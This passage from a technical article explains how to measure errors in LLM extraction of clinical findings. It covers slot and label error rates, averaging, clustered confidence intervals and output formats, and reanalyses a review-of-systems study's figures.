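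1 − F1 = (*S* + (*D* + *I*)/2) / (*C* + *S* + (*D* + *I*)/2)

A missed or spurious item therefore has half the weight of a substitution. This is Manning's complaint from the other side. He objected that a boundary error costs too much next to a miss, and Makhoul and colleagues objected that misses and insertions cost too little. Their remedy is the *slot error rate*, which gives all three the same weight and divides by the number of annotated items:

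slot error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / (*C* + *S* + *D*)

Counting only spans and matching them one-to-one in the constructed output gives *C* = 2, *S* = 2 ("fever" and one pain), *D* = 1 and *I* = 2 (the other pain and the headache). The slot error rate is 5/5, or 100%. For the best systems in three MUC tests, the slot error rate was roughly 1.5 times (1 − F1).

A slot error rate can exceed 100%. Makhoul and colleagues compare a system that returns nothing with one that misses every annotated item and also returns spurious items equal to 20% of the annotated total. The first scores 100% and the second 120%, which reflects the extra work of deleting the spurious items. Chinchor and Sundheim's official MUC-5 measure adds spurious items to the denominator, so it can't exceed 100% and would give both systems the same score of 100%.

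For the constructed output, the MUC-5 denominator is 7 instead of 5, and the error rate is 71% (or 57% with MUC-5's half credit for near misses). Readers should work out the denominator from the counts where they can, because the choice changes the error rate. For Llama 3.1 without the linking step, Nghiem and colleagues count 149 exact-match errors, which are 39.4% of matches and errors combined but 43.8% of the 340 annotated entities.

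Error rates are most useful when they estimate how much a person would have to correct. For output with spans and attributes, that takes two counts. Let *E* be the number of exact matches, *R* the returned entities that overlap an annotated span without being identical to it, *U* the missed (under-detected) entities and *O* the spurious (over-detected) ones. Then

span errors = *R* + *U* + *O*

label errors = 2(*E* + *R* + *U* + *O*) − correct labels

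The denominator is the number of annotated entities for the span error rate and twice that number for the label error rate, because each entity has two labels, status and body system.

In the constructed output, *E* = 2, *R* = 3, *U* = 1 and *O* = 1. Both pains count toward *R*, so this method is not one-to-one, and *E* + *R* + *U* is 6 although there are only 5 annotated entities. The span error rate is (3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 100%. Five returned entities match something, and 9 of their 10 labels are correct, the exception being the status of the cough. This gives 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 label errors and a label error rate of 5/10 = 50%.

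An empty output would also have a span error rate of 100%, so the span error rate does not distinguish it from this fairly useful output. The label error rate does, because it would be 100% for the empty output. The label error rate also depends on the pairing. With one-to-one matching, the second pain moves from *R* to *O*. The span error rate stays at 100%, but the label error rate rises to 70% because both labels of the second pain now count as wrong.

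Rearranging the two formulas shows why the rates can be far apart. Let *N* be the number of annotated entities and *w* the number of wrong labels on entities that the system did find:

span error rate = (*U* + *O*)/*N* + *R*/*N*

label error rate = (*U* + *O*)/*N* + *w*/(2*N*)

Missed and spurious entities contribute equally to the span error rate and the label error rate. Boundary errors affect only the span error rate, and wrong labels on found entities affect only the label error rate, at half weight. A system that often rewords the text but finds and labels entities correctly will therefore have a much higher span error rate than label error rate.

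The formulas also show that a label error rate is a poor measure of labeling when a system misses or invents many entities. In the constructed output, four of the five label errors come from the dizziness and the headache. Attribute accuracy on detected entities excludes both, so 9 of 10 labels are right and the error rate is 10% instead of 50%.

The MUC-5 organizers faced the same choice and printed both versions. In their sample report, on articles about joint ventures, the error rate is 61% when the fields of missed and spurious objects count and 36% when they do not. Chinchor and Sundheim made the stricter version official, but noted that opinions differ with the application. The stricter version is probably better for estimating how much work it would take to correct a system's output, which matters when deciding whether to use the system. The other version is more informative for improving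 how a system handles negation.

### Averaging by entity, by note or by type

An evaluator with many notes can pool all the entities and calculate one score, which is called *micro-averaging*, or score each note and average the results. Impresso's *Evaluation settings*, which gives the scoring rules for a contest in finding names in historical newspapers, includes both methods.

Suppose one note has 20 annotated entities, and the system returns 20 and gets 18 right. A second note has 2, and the system returns 2 and gets 1 right. The pooled F1 is 19/22, or 0.86, while the average of the two notes' F1 scores, 0.90 and 0.50, is 0.70. The pooled score estimates how well the system does on a typical entity, and the average estimates how well it does on a typical note. A long templated review of systems with twenty denied symptoms can dominate a pooled score.

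Notes with nothing to extract complicate averaging F1 by note. If a review of systems says only "Noncontributory" and the system correctly returns nothing, F1 is 0/0, so the evaluator has to count it as a perfect score or leave the note out. If the system returns one spurious symptom, F1 is 0. Pooling counts across notes avoids the problem, but then correctly returning nothing doesn't raise the score.

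Another method is to calculate a score for each type of entity and average the scores, which *CardioLM* and the SemEval-2013 organizers call *macro-averaging*. This gives every type the same weight, however rare it is. In the drug-name contest, a dictionary-based entry from the US National Library of Medicine had a pooled F1 of 0.704 and a macro-average of 0.581, mainly because it scored zero on substances that are not approved for human use. With 14 body systems, some of which appear only a few times in a test set, the two averages can easily differ, as they do for the cardiorespiratory system of Bai and colleagues.

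### Sorting errors by cause

Counting errors shows that the model got the status of the cough wrong, but not why. It may have failed to apply "Denies" to the second item in a list. The dizziness could be missing because the model stopped early or because a previous step cut off the end of the section, and these problems would need different fixes. Finding the causes usually requires reading the errors one by one.

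In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to classify errors more systematically. They ran four extraction programs, developed at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Kentucky, on 4,237 notes from three other hospital systems. The programs looked for delirium, falls, limits on daily activities and social problems such as food insecurity. They made 1,187 distinct errors (707 false positives and 480 false negatives), which trained annotators sorted into 25 classes.

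The most common types of error were implied inference (the note suggests the finding without stating it), negation and exclusion. The causes varied by finding. The programs often missed patients who needed help moving from a bed to a chair, because clinicians describe this in many ways. False positives for falls had a wider range of causes, partly because "fall" has several meanings.

Sorting the errors into classes was hard for both people and models. The annotators' agreement was 0.60 in the first phase and 0.68 in the second. Liu and colleagues then gave six LLMs the class definitions, guidelines and examples. The best, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 0.505 with 26 classes and 0.637 when the researchers reduced them to 15. The smallest, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.118 and 0.205. Newer models would probably do better, but if trained people often disagree about the cause of an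 error, a higher score against one set of labels would not mean much. Fewer, broader classes are probably more reliable but less detailed.

The LLMs were better at explaining the errors of rule-based programs than those of trained taggers. A rule-based program misses a phrase because no rule covers it, and a reader can often work that out from the sentence. A trained model's errors can't be traced this way. An LLM extractor is probably like the trained model in this respect, and it can also report a headache that the note doesn't mention, which is a kind of error the 25 classes were not designed to cover.

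The framework leaves out mistakes in the reference annotations because Liu and colleagues wanted to study only the programs' errors. Most evaluators cannot separate the two in advance, so their list of causes should include "the annotation is wrong". Recording whether each error would change the patient's record is also useful. In the constructed output, the errors involving the cough, the dizziness and the headache would change it.

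## Why one study reports 28% span errors and 14.5% label errors

Nghiem and colleagues published their review-of-systems study in two versions. The 2025 version tested four models on 36 public MTSamples notes containing 341 annotated entities. The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, through ChatGPT. The other three, Mistral, Llama and Gemma, are open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. GPT-4o had the lowest error rates, 28.2% for spans and 14.5% for labels.

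Most of the span errors were differences in wording, and most of the label errors were not actually labeling mistakes. The counts therefore don't show that GPT-4o is about twice as good at describing findings as at locating them.

### Splitting GPT-4o's two rates

The table splits both rates by type of error. The span error rate is the number of span errors divided by the 341 annotated entities, and the label error rate is the number of label errors divided by those entities' 682 labels (a status and a body system for each).

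| Outcome | Entities | Points of span error rate | Wrong labels | Points of label error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 256 | – | – | – |
| Boundary error | 57 | 16.7 | – | – |
| Missed entity | 32 | 9.4 | 64 | 9.4 |
| Spurious entity | 7 | 2.1 | 14 | 2.1 |
| Found, wrong status | 6 | – | 6 | 0.9 |
| Found, wrong body system | 15 | – | 15 | 2.2 |
| **Total errors** | | **28.2** | **99** | **14.5** |

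(The points do not always add up exactly, because of rounding. Exact matches, boundary errors and missed entities come to 345 instead of 341, probably because a phrase that the model split in two counts twice.)

Missed and spurious entities account for 11.4 points of both the 28.2% span error rate and the 14.5% label error rate. The span error rate is higher because boundary errors add 16.7 points to it, while wrong attributes add 3.1 points to the label error rate.

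Of the 99 label errors, 78 belong to entities that GPT-4o missed or made up. Even if it had correctly labeled every entity it found and copied every span exactly, its label and span error rates would each have been 11.4%.

GPT-4o found 313 entities and got the status wrong for 6 of them (1.9%) and the body system wrong for 15 (4.8%). Counting missed and spurious entities as errors raises the status error rate to 45/341 (13.2%).

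Dividing by labels instead of entities makes the result look a little better as well. Between 15 and 21 of the found entities have at least one wrong attribute, depending on how many have both wrong. Adding the 39 missed and spurious entities gives 54 to 60 entities with something wrong besides the wording, or 16% to 18% of the 341. The difference is small here because there are only two attributes and GPT-4o rarely got either wrong, but it can be much larger with more attributes. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested five models on describing planned care, such as a repeat blood test. Given the span, the models chose the right type of action 85% to 91% of the time but got all four fixed-choice fields right only 18% to 35% of the time.

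### The open models

The open models had span error rates of 30.5% to 36.7% and label error rates of 24.3% to 27.3%. Their span error rates were 2 to 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but their label error rates were 10 to 13 points higher.

Body system errors explain much of the difference between the open models and GPT-4o. The open models gave the wrong status to 2.4% to 6.3% of the entities they found, close to GPT-4o's 1.9%, but gave the wrong body system to 11.9% to 16.9%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4o. Since each entity has two labels, wrong attributes add roughly 6 to 12 points to an open model's label error rate, compared with 3.1 for GPT-4o. The remaining 12 or more points must come from missed and spurious entities, so the open models did somewhat worse on those too.

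Judging by span error rates, the best open model is nearly as good as GPT-4o for a user who only needs the list of findings. But the open models leave about three times as many headings to fix, which matters if the user also needs each finding under the right heading.

### How far the figures could move

The 36 notes are a small sample, and another 36 would have given different rates. The simplest way to estimate how different is to treat every entity as an independent trial. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a 95% confidence interval around a proportion *p* measured on *n* items:

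*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the span error rate, *p* = 0.282 and *n* = 341 give an interval of 4.8 points either way, or about 23% to 33%. This is approximate because the 341 entities exclude spurious ones, but those are only 7 of the 96 errors. For the label error rate, *n* = 682 gives 2.6 points either way, which is too narrow because a missed entity loses both of its labels at once. Treating each entity as one item gives about 3.5 points.

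The best open model's span error rate, 30.5%, is well inside GPT-4o's interval, and the two models differ by only about 8 errors. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, because both were tested on the same notes and probably made errors on some of the same ones. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each item and then an interval for the average difference, which is usually narrower.

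*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* compared two BERT taggers whose relaxed F1 intervals, 0.794 to 0.863 and 0.806 to 0.870, overlap almost completely. When both were compared on the same documents, the second scored 0.009 higher, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.015, so its small advantage was probably real. A similar comparison could show whether GPT-4o's 8-error lead on spans is real. Its lead on labels, about 10 points over even the best open model, is much harder to attribute to chance.

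### One note with 15 missed entities

The formula above assumes that errors are independent, but in one note in the study a single failure kept 15 entities from reaching the model. SecTag, the catalog of headings that the pipeline uses to find the ROS section, captured only part of it in that note.

These 15 entities are almost half of the 32 that GPT-4o missed. They add 4.4 points each to the span and label error rates, which would otherwise have been 23.8% and 10.1%. Their 30 labels make up nearly a third of all label errors, though GPT-4o was never given the text.

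These errors should count against the pipeline, because a hospital that installed it would also get the faulty segmentation, but arguably not against the model. Reporting separate error rates for the model and the pipeline would help. The data cannot show how often SecTag fails in this way, since one failure in 36 notes is compatible with a failure rate well below 1% or above 10%.

Errors can also cluster within a note because one clinician writes the whole section, often in one style. A single "Denies" may apply to a dozen symptoms, so a model that misreads it gets all of their statuses wrong.

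Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if entities in the same note are no more alike than entities in different notes and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which is about students taught in groups, gives the *design effect* for groups of size *m*:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

To be as informative as an independent sample, a clustered sample must be larger by a factor equal to the design effect. At a fixed sample size, the interval widens by the square root of the design effect. In practice, most values of ρ are between 0 and 0.20.

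Nghiem and colleagues do not report ρ, but another clinical extraction study gives an idea of its size. Elgaar and Amiri used a tagger to find medical decisions in discharge summaries and calculated intervals that allow for clustering. The tagger found 54.5% of 1,954 drug-related decisions, with an interval of 48.6% to 59.7%. That is about 2.5 times as wide as the interval from the simple formula, which would be 2.2 points either way. With 53 summaries and about 37 such decisions in each, this implies a ρ of about 0.15. The same calculation gives only 0.03 for decisions that define a medical problem.

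Here is what these values would do to GPT-4o's span error rate:

| ρ | 9.5 entities per note | 28 entities per note |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.8 points | ±4.8 points |
| 0.03 | ±5.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| 0.15 | ±7.2 points | ±10.7 points |
| 0.20 | ±7.8 points | ±12.1 points |

The middle column is calculated as if the 341 entities were spread evenly over 36 notes. The right column may be more accurate. In the 2026 version of the study, half of the 24 notes have an ROS with almost no detail, so the other 12 probably hold most of the 340 entities, or about 28 each. The 2025 version has 12 more notes but only one more entity, which suggests the additional notes contained very little. If so, a reasonable guess for the span error rate is 28%, give or take 6 to 11 points.

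Miller found effects of similar size in tests of language models on other tasks. On three public benchmarks with related questions, accounting for how the questions were related made the standard error 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large.

### Resampling by note

Researchers do not need to guess ρ if they have the results for each note. They can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which estimates the interval by drawing new samples from the notes they already have. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the procedure for repeated diagnostic tests on the same pigs. For this study, it would go as follows:

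1. Draw 36 notes at random from the 36, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some notes will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every entity in each drawn note, with all of its errors.
3. Calculate the error rate for this new set.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The note with the missing text would be absent from about 36% of the samples and appear at least twice in about 26%. Suppose it had 20 entities, the 15 that GPT-4o missed and five that it got right. The span error rate would be 25.2% without this note and 30.7% if the note appeared twice and everything else stayed the same. Resampling single entities instead of whole notes would spread the 15 misses across the samples and hide most of this variation.

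The number of entities also varies from sample to sample. *Improving Phenotyping of Patients With Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases*, a French study that tested a tagger on 20 discharge summaries, found 1,292 names of laboratory tests in them. Resampling by summary gave a 95% interval of 1,010 to 1,603 for that count.

The Japanese study also had 36 test documents, and it bootstrapped its intervals from 2,000 samples of whole documents. With 12,919 distinct entities in the test set, the simple formula would give an interval of less than one point either way, but the bootstrapped interval for the study's clinical BERT tagger was about 3.5 points either way. When each document has enough text, the interval's width depends far more on the number of documents than on the number of entities.

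With so few notes, even a cluster bootstrap probably gives intervals that are too narrow. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common way of adjusting the bootstrap for clustering is valid only when there are many clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrapped intervals were also too narrow. With small sets of related questions, even intervals from the formula that adjusts for clustering contained the true score too rarely.

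For independent items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples than the simple formula for proportions. The choice makes almost no difference here. For 96 errors in 341 entities, the Wilson interval is 23.6% to 33.1%, and the simple formula gives 23.4% to 32.9%. Both formulas assume independent items, and the 341 entities are not independent. The remedy is to annotate more notes. Annotating five entities in each of 70 notes would be more informative than annotating 28 in each of 12, though it would probably cost more, since someone has to find and read the additional notes.

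The model's randomness is another source of variation. The 2025 version used a temperature of 1, at which the model chooses its words partly at random, so a second run would probably give somewhat different counts. The 2026 version used a temperature of 0 to make the output repeatable. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the model's average score and increase the differences between items. The alternative is to run each note several times and average the results. In Miller's worked example, a second run reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also contributes variance.

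### The 2026 version

The later version has 24 notes: 15 consultations, 4 emergency department notes, 3 progress notes and 2 discharge summaries. Two biology undergraduates annotated them independently, two professors reviewed the annotations, and an experienced doctor made the final corrections. This version no longer tests GPT-4o. Its models are Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss (20 billion). Nghiem and colleagues also added the step that links each returned entity to a stretch of the note, and they report every result with and without it.

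These are the span results without linking. The paper gives exact and relaxed matches, from which the boundary errors follow by subtraction.

| Model | Exact | Boundary | Missed | Spurious | Published error rate | Errors / 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 229 | 34 | 80 | 35 | 39.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma | 276 | 28 | 43 | 16 | 23.9% | 25.6% |
| Mistral | 260 | 38 | 47 | 24 | 29.5% | 32.1% |
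| gpt-oss | 278 | 39 | 27 | 56 | 30.5% | 35.9% |

The last two columns differ because the paper doesn't calculate the error rate the way it defines it. It defines the rate as errors divided by all annotated entities, which for Gemma would be 87/340, or 25.6%. The published 23.9% is 87/363, where 363 is the number of exact matches plus errors. One clue to the mismatch is that Gemma's accuracy (81.2%) and error rate (23.9%) add up to more than 100%. Spurious entities alone could cause that, but the two percentages also have different denominators.

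The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. With linking, the published error rates are 24.6% for gpt-oss and 26.1% for Llama, but dividing by the 340 annotated entities gives 27.9% for gpt-oss and 26.8% for Llama. The order changes because gpt-oss returned many more spurious entities, and the published method adds these to the denominator as well as to the errors, which dilutes their effect. Comparisons between the two versions should use 340, because GPT-4o's 28.2% also divides by annotated entities. Gemma's 25.6% is then slightly better than GPT-4o's rate, but the notes are different and the gap is well within the margin of error.

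The exact-match F1 scores have a related problem because their recall leaves out the annotated entities for which the model returned the wrong span. Gemma's F1 of 0.864 comes from a precision of 276/320 and a recall of 276/319, where 319 is the sum of exact matches and missed entities. With all 340 annotated entities in the denominator, recall falls from 0.865 to 0.812 and F1 to 0.836. The same correction lowers Llama's F1 from 0.755 to 0.718, Mistral's from 0.827 to 0.785 and gpt-oss's from 0.820 to 0.780.

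In effect, the paper counts each boundary error once, as a spurious entity, instead of as both spurious and missed. This gives the same F1 as Ortmann's proposal to count it as half spurious and half missed, so 0.864 is a defensible score, but it isn't comparable with exact F1 scores from studies that follow the usual convention.

Elsewhere the paper understates how accurately its models identified status, because it divides by all 340 annotated entities instead of only those the model matched. It reports that gpt-oss, with linking, reached 96.5% status accuracy under the relaxed matching rule. That is 328 of 340, but gpt-oss matched only 332 entities, so its accuracy on those was 98.8%. For exact matches, the paper reports status accuracy of up to 84.7%, or 288 of 340. But gpt-oss had 291 exact matches, so it misread the status of only 3.

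The other models' counts can be worked out from the published F1 scores. The results below are with linking, and the percentages in brackets are shares of the entities each model found under relaxed matching.

| Model | Found | Wrong status | Wrong body system | Span error rate | Label error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 302 | 9 (3.0%) | 42 (13.9%) | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemma | 317 | 7 (2.2%) | 32 (10.1%) | 17.6% | 15.4% |
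| Mistral | 318 | 5 (1.6%) | 57 (17.9%) | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss | 332 | 4 (1.2%) | 57 (17.2%) | 27.9% | 24.9% |

Much as with the open models in 2025, wrong statuses are rare and wrong body systems fairly common. But these models' span and label error rates are only 2 to 5 percentage points apart, compared with nearly 14 for GPT-4o. They made 27 to 44 boundary errors against GPT-4o's 57, and they chose the wrong body system two to four times as often as GPT-4o did. The two-to-one ratio of span to label errors in the 2025 abstract is specific to GPT-4o on those notes.

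The 2026 paper again reports that SecTag cut off part of one note's ROS section, causing 15 missed entities. If no model received that text, every model should have missed at least 15, so it is hard to explain why gpt-oss with linking missed 11. The linking step always picks some stretch of text, and it matched some invented symptoms to real ones in the note, which may account for part of the improvement.

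## Checking spans: missed, misbounded and invented findings

To find out why a system missed, misbounded or invented a finding, an evaluator needs to compare the whole note, the part of it that the pipeline passed to the model, and the model's original answer. If the pipeline saves only the final table, after later steps have edited the answer, the evaluator can't recover the model's input or its original answer.

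### How each error arises

LLMs write new text instead of labeling the note's own words, so they can reword a finding. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes how models tend to "fix" a text while copying it, for example by correcting typos or changing capital letters. In one test sentence, the model changed "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens". Clinical notes are full of typos and odd spacing that models could change in the same way. This tendency probably also explains why the models of Nghiem and colleagues turned "concerns about her skin" into "skin concerns". When a model rewords a finding, the string it returns usually does not occur in the note, but its main words do, close together.

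Splitting has a different cause. The models list "muscle or joint pain" as two complaints, as many people would. Two returned entities that overlap one annotated entity indicate a split.

Dropping one item from a joined phrase is more serious and easier to overlook. The models reduced "darkening of the skin or eyes" to "darkening of the eyes". Because the two strings overlap, relaxed matching accepts the answer, and an evaluator who reads only the unmatched entities will miss the error. One way to catch it is to list, for every overlapping pair, the annotated words that are missing from the output. The list would include "skin" for this pair, but only a plural ending for "fevers" and "fever".

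When the pipeline fails to find a section correctly, models miss a run of neighboring entities, like the 15 lost from one note in the review-of-systems study. If several models miss the same neighboring entities, the evaluator should check whether the text the pipeline gave the models contains those entities. If it doesn't, changing the prompt will not help.

Models are most likely to invent findings when there is little to extract. One section in the study read "As above. No nausea, vomiting, or diarrhea." and the models returned fever, headache and back pain. "As above" refers to an earlier part of the note, which the pipeline had not passed to the models, so they probably returned symptoms that are common in such sections. An evaluator should search the whole note before calling a finding invented, because the HPI may well mention a fever, although the model would still have produced it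 without seeing that text. A few-shot model may also copy symptoms from the prompt's examples, so those are worth checking too.

The pipeline filters out some stray phrases by deleting any that the model puts in a category other than the 14 body systems. This can remove "Noncontributory", but an invented fever passes because fever belongs under the constitutional system.

### Which findings are hardest to mark

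In *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text* (Nghiem, Le and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers studied what makes an entity hard to extract. They annotated 1,449 entities in 61 MTSamples notes, covering the chief complaint, the HPI, and the patient's past, family and social history. They then fine-tuned seven clinical taggers and compared them with GPT-4o, which they gave instructions but no examples.

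Longer entities were harder. For the tagger with the lowest error rate, a version of GatorTron that also received the output of an older extraction program, the average lengths were:

| Outcome | Average length in tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.8 |
| Boundary error | 4.7 |
| Missed entity | 3.3 |
| Spurious entity | 2.0 |

Note length mattered much less. Longer notes had more errors (a correlation of 0.62), but the error rate hardly changed with length (0.03). With only 61 notes, the true correlation between length and error rate could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a modest effect is still possible. The notes averaged only about 730 tokens, so the result may not hold for a fifty-page record.

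The tagger did better on chief complaints and on past and social history when they were in their own headed sections, but headings made no difference for the HPI.

Symptoms were among the hardest entities. Excluding boundary errors, the tagger's error rate was 94% for the 268 symptoms that accompanied the main complaint, compared with 18% for family history. About 13 of those 94 percentage points came from text that the tagger found but assigned to the wrong category. The rest came from misses and spurious entities, probably in part because the scheme counts a symptom in this category only if it belongs to the current illness. GPT-4o's overall error rate was 164%, and it returned 1,498 spurious entities, more than the annotators had marked in total. Without examples, a model has little information about which mentions the annotators would leave out.

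Elgaar and Amiri also found that their tagger identified 58% of decisions by exact match when the text was terse, with few words like "the" and "you", but only 24% when it was wordiest. Counting overlapping spans as matches narrowed the gap from 34 points to 12, so much of the difficulty with wordy text is placing the boundaries. If this carries over to symptoms, the narrative HPI should produce more boundary errors than a terse ROS list.

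Symptoms also have less clear boundaries than drug names. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, a BERT tagger's F1 on symptoms was 0.380 with strict matching and 0.672 with relaxed matching. For drugs, the scores were 0.734 and 0.886.

### Open models against BERT taggers

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* compares nine open LLMs with two BERT taggers on the same 433 sentences from published case reports. The annotation scheme has 113 categories. The researchers tested each LLM zero-shot and again after fine-tuning it on the same 1,672 labeled sentences they used to train the taggers. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models, with 95% intervals.

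| Model | Relaxed F1 | Exact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UTH-BERT (trained on clinical records) | 0.836 (0.794–0.863) | 0.764 (0.722–0.789) |
| NICT-BERT (trained on Wikipedia) | 0.841 (0.806–0.870) | 0.803 (0.767–0.837) |
| MedGemma 27B, zero-shot | 0.337 (0.317–0.356) | 0.218 (0.197–0.239) |
| MedGemma 27B, fine-tuned | 0.908 (0.887–0.915) | 0.871 (0.844–0.878) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 0.273 (0.245–0.299) | 0.159 (0.139–0.178) |
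| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.914 (0.900–0.922) | 0.880 (0.858–0.887) |
| LLM-jp 1.8B, fine-tuned | 0.833 (0.807–0.856) | 0.780 (0.751–0.804) |

(The scores of trained systems are averages over three training runs, and their intervals come from one of those runs.)

No zero-shot model came close to the taggers. MedGemma, the best of the zero-shot models, returned about 18 entities per sentence where the annotators had marked about 30, and fewer than half of the entities it returned were right. These results reflect category errors as well as span errors, because even a relaxed match needs the right category out of more than a hundred. Badly formatted answers were not the main problem, since software that forced a valid format and a permitted category changed relaxed F1 by no more than 0.014 either way for seven of the nine models.

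Fine-tuning reversed the ranking, with all eight LLMs of at least 13 billion parameters outscoring both taggers and only the smallest LLM failing to do so. It also seems to have taught the models where the annotators end a span. MedGemma's exact F1 was 65% of its relaxed F1 in the zero-shot test and 96% after fine-tuning, even though the zero-shot prompt included instructions to copy expressions as written and keep them short. The fine-tuned models still made some boundary errors. For example, one split a phrase meaning "superficial layer of the dermis" into "dermis" and "superficial layer".

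The LLMs' lead depended on the maximum answer length set in the software that runs them. With a cap of 900 tokens, the eight larger models scored 0.817 to 0.830, slightly below the taggers. The answers for about a fifth of the sentences hit the cap. These sentences had about 79 entities each, against 18 in the others, and held half of all the annotated entities. The models found 57% to 59% of the entities in these sentences and 91% to 94% in the rest. UTH-BERT, which doesn't write out a list, found 80% in the crowded sentences and 85% in the rest, so crowded sentences are somewhat harder, but the cap caused most of the LLMs' drop. Raising it to 4,096 tokens left only two or three sentences cut off for most models.

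An evaluator can recognize a cut-off answer by its missing closing bracket and by missed findings that cluster at the end of the note. A templated review of systems with dozens of denied symptoms, each with a status and a body system, could also exceed a low output limit.

### Asking for output that points to the note

Asking a model for the position of each finding is a poor way to connect its answer to the note, because LLMs read text in tokens and can't reliably count characters. Semin and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for the character positions of names in ordinary text and measured an F1 of 28%, compared with 82% when they asked for the names themselves. Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight models on five output formats. On two standard sets of general text, the average F1 was 54%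 with character positions and 92% with the best format.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found the same on 68 discharge summaries. GPT-5.2 and two Claude models found 2% to 9% of the annotated mentions when they had to give positions, and 32% to 55% when they gave the string and its occurrence number instead ("hypertension", 3 for the third mention). The researchers work for a company that sells competing software, which helped produce the reference annotations, about 350 per summary. The low recall may therefore be partly unfair to the LLMs, but both formats were scored against the same reference.

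The best format in the fine-tuning study was a tagged copy, in which the model rewrites the text with a marker around each finding:

> Denies [chest pain], [cough] or [dizziness].

A tagged copy gives the position of each finding, even if the same word occurs several times. A program can easily check the copy by removing the markers and comparing the result with the original. Any difference is something the model changed or added. Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to write such copies of Japanese case reports. The model's exact F1 on disease names was 78.4%, against 73.7% for a BERT tagger. They credit the format for the model's more complete spans, since the tagger sometimes returned fragments, such as "Hb8" from a hemoglobin value of 8.1.

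The drawback of a tagged copy is that the model has to write out the whole note to mark a few findings. A long note may then exceed the output limit, and the model has more text in which to make unwanted corrections. Tagging also doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right findings. In the medical-history study, GPT-4o produced 1,498 spurious entities in output with tagged spans.

A list of strings is shorter but can be ambiguous when a string appears more than once. *Extracting Knowledge From Scientific Texts on Patient-Derived Cancer Models* gives the example of "ALK", a gene named several times in one short passage. In a clinical note, "cough" may appear in both the HPI and the ROS. Adding an occurrence number helps identify which one is meant. On a test that Semin and colleagues designed around repeated strings, this raised Llama's F1 from 49% to 87%, but it made no clear difference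 on texts with few repeats.

Another option is to ask for the original wording of each finding and, in a separate field, a standardized English name, as the prompt in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* does. Giving the standardized name its own field may make the model less likely to reword the original.

### Checking that the string occurs in the note

Whatever the format, a program can check that each returned string is in the note. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026), a paper on crop research, describes a sensible order for this check. The program looks for the exact string first, then ignores differences in capitalization, then spacing, and finally punctuation.

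What to do with strings that fail is a harder decision. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, the plan for a study of a connective-tissue disorder, treats them as hallucinations and discards them. Here is what that rule would do to some of the errors above, plus a constructed one in the last row:

| Returned | Text in the note | In the note? | Effect of the rule |
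|---|---|---|---|
| fever | fevers | yes, inside "fevers" | keeps a real finding |
| skin concerns | concerns about her skin | no | discards a real finding |
| muscle pain | muscle or joint pain | no | discards a real finding |
| darkening of the eyes | darkening of the skin or eyes | no | discards half of a real finding |
| headache | nothing similar | no | discards an invention |
| rash | injured in a car crash | yes, inside "crash" | keeps an invention |

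Requiring whole-word matches would flag the rash but also reject "fever". Discarding "skin concerns" turns a boundary error into a missed entity, which leaves the span error rate unchanged but can add as many as two label errors. It seems better to send spans that fail the check to a person, or to a second step that looks for the original wording.

Semin and colleagues built a method that forces a model to copy each finding word for word from the input text. When the model starts to write a finding, the software blocks every token that is not in the text. The model can then only continue with the words that follow in the text or end the string. The method needs access to the model's inner workings, so it suits open models that a hospital runs itself. It helped most on text with unusual spacing, and on other text, scores were about the same as without it.

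It could also make invented findings harder to detect, though. Suppose the model has begun an entry for the "As above" section and would have written "fever". The software blocks that word, so the model has to write something else from the line, perhaps "nausea", and the output contains no sign that anything went wrong.

### Linking by meaning

Nghiem and colleagues let the model generate free text. Their linking step then replaces each returned phrase with the run of words in the section closest to it in meaning, measured by cosine similarity. If the model returns "fever" for the seven-word line "As above. No nausea, vomiting, or diarrhea.", there are 28 possible runs, and none mentions fever.

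The published exact-match error rates fell from 23.9–39.4% to 17.1–26.1%. The table shows the counts before and after linking.

| Model | Error rate | Exact | Boundary | Missed | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
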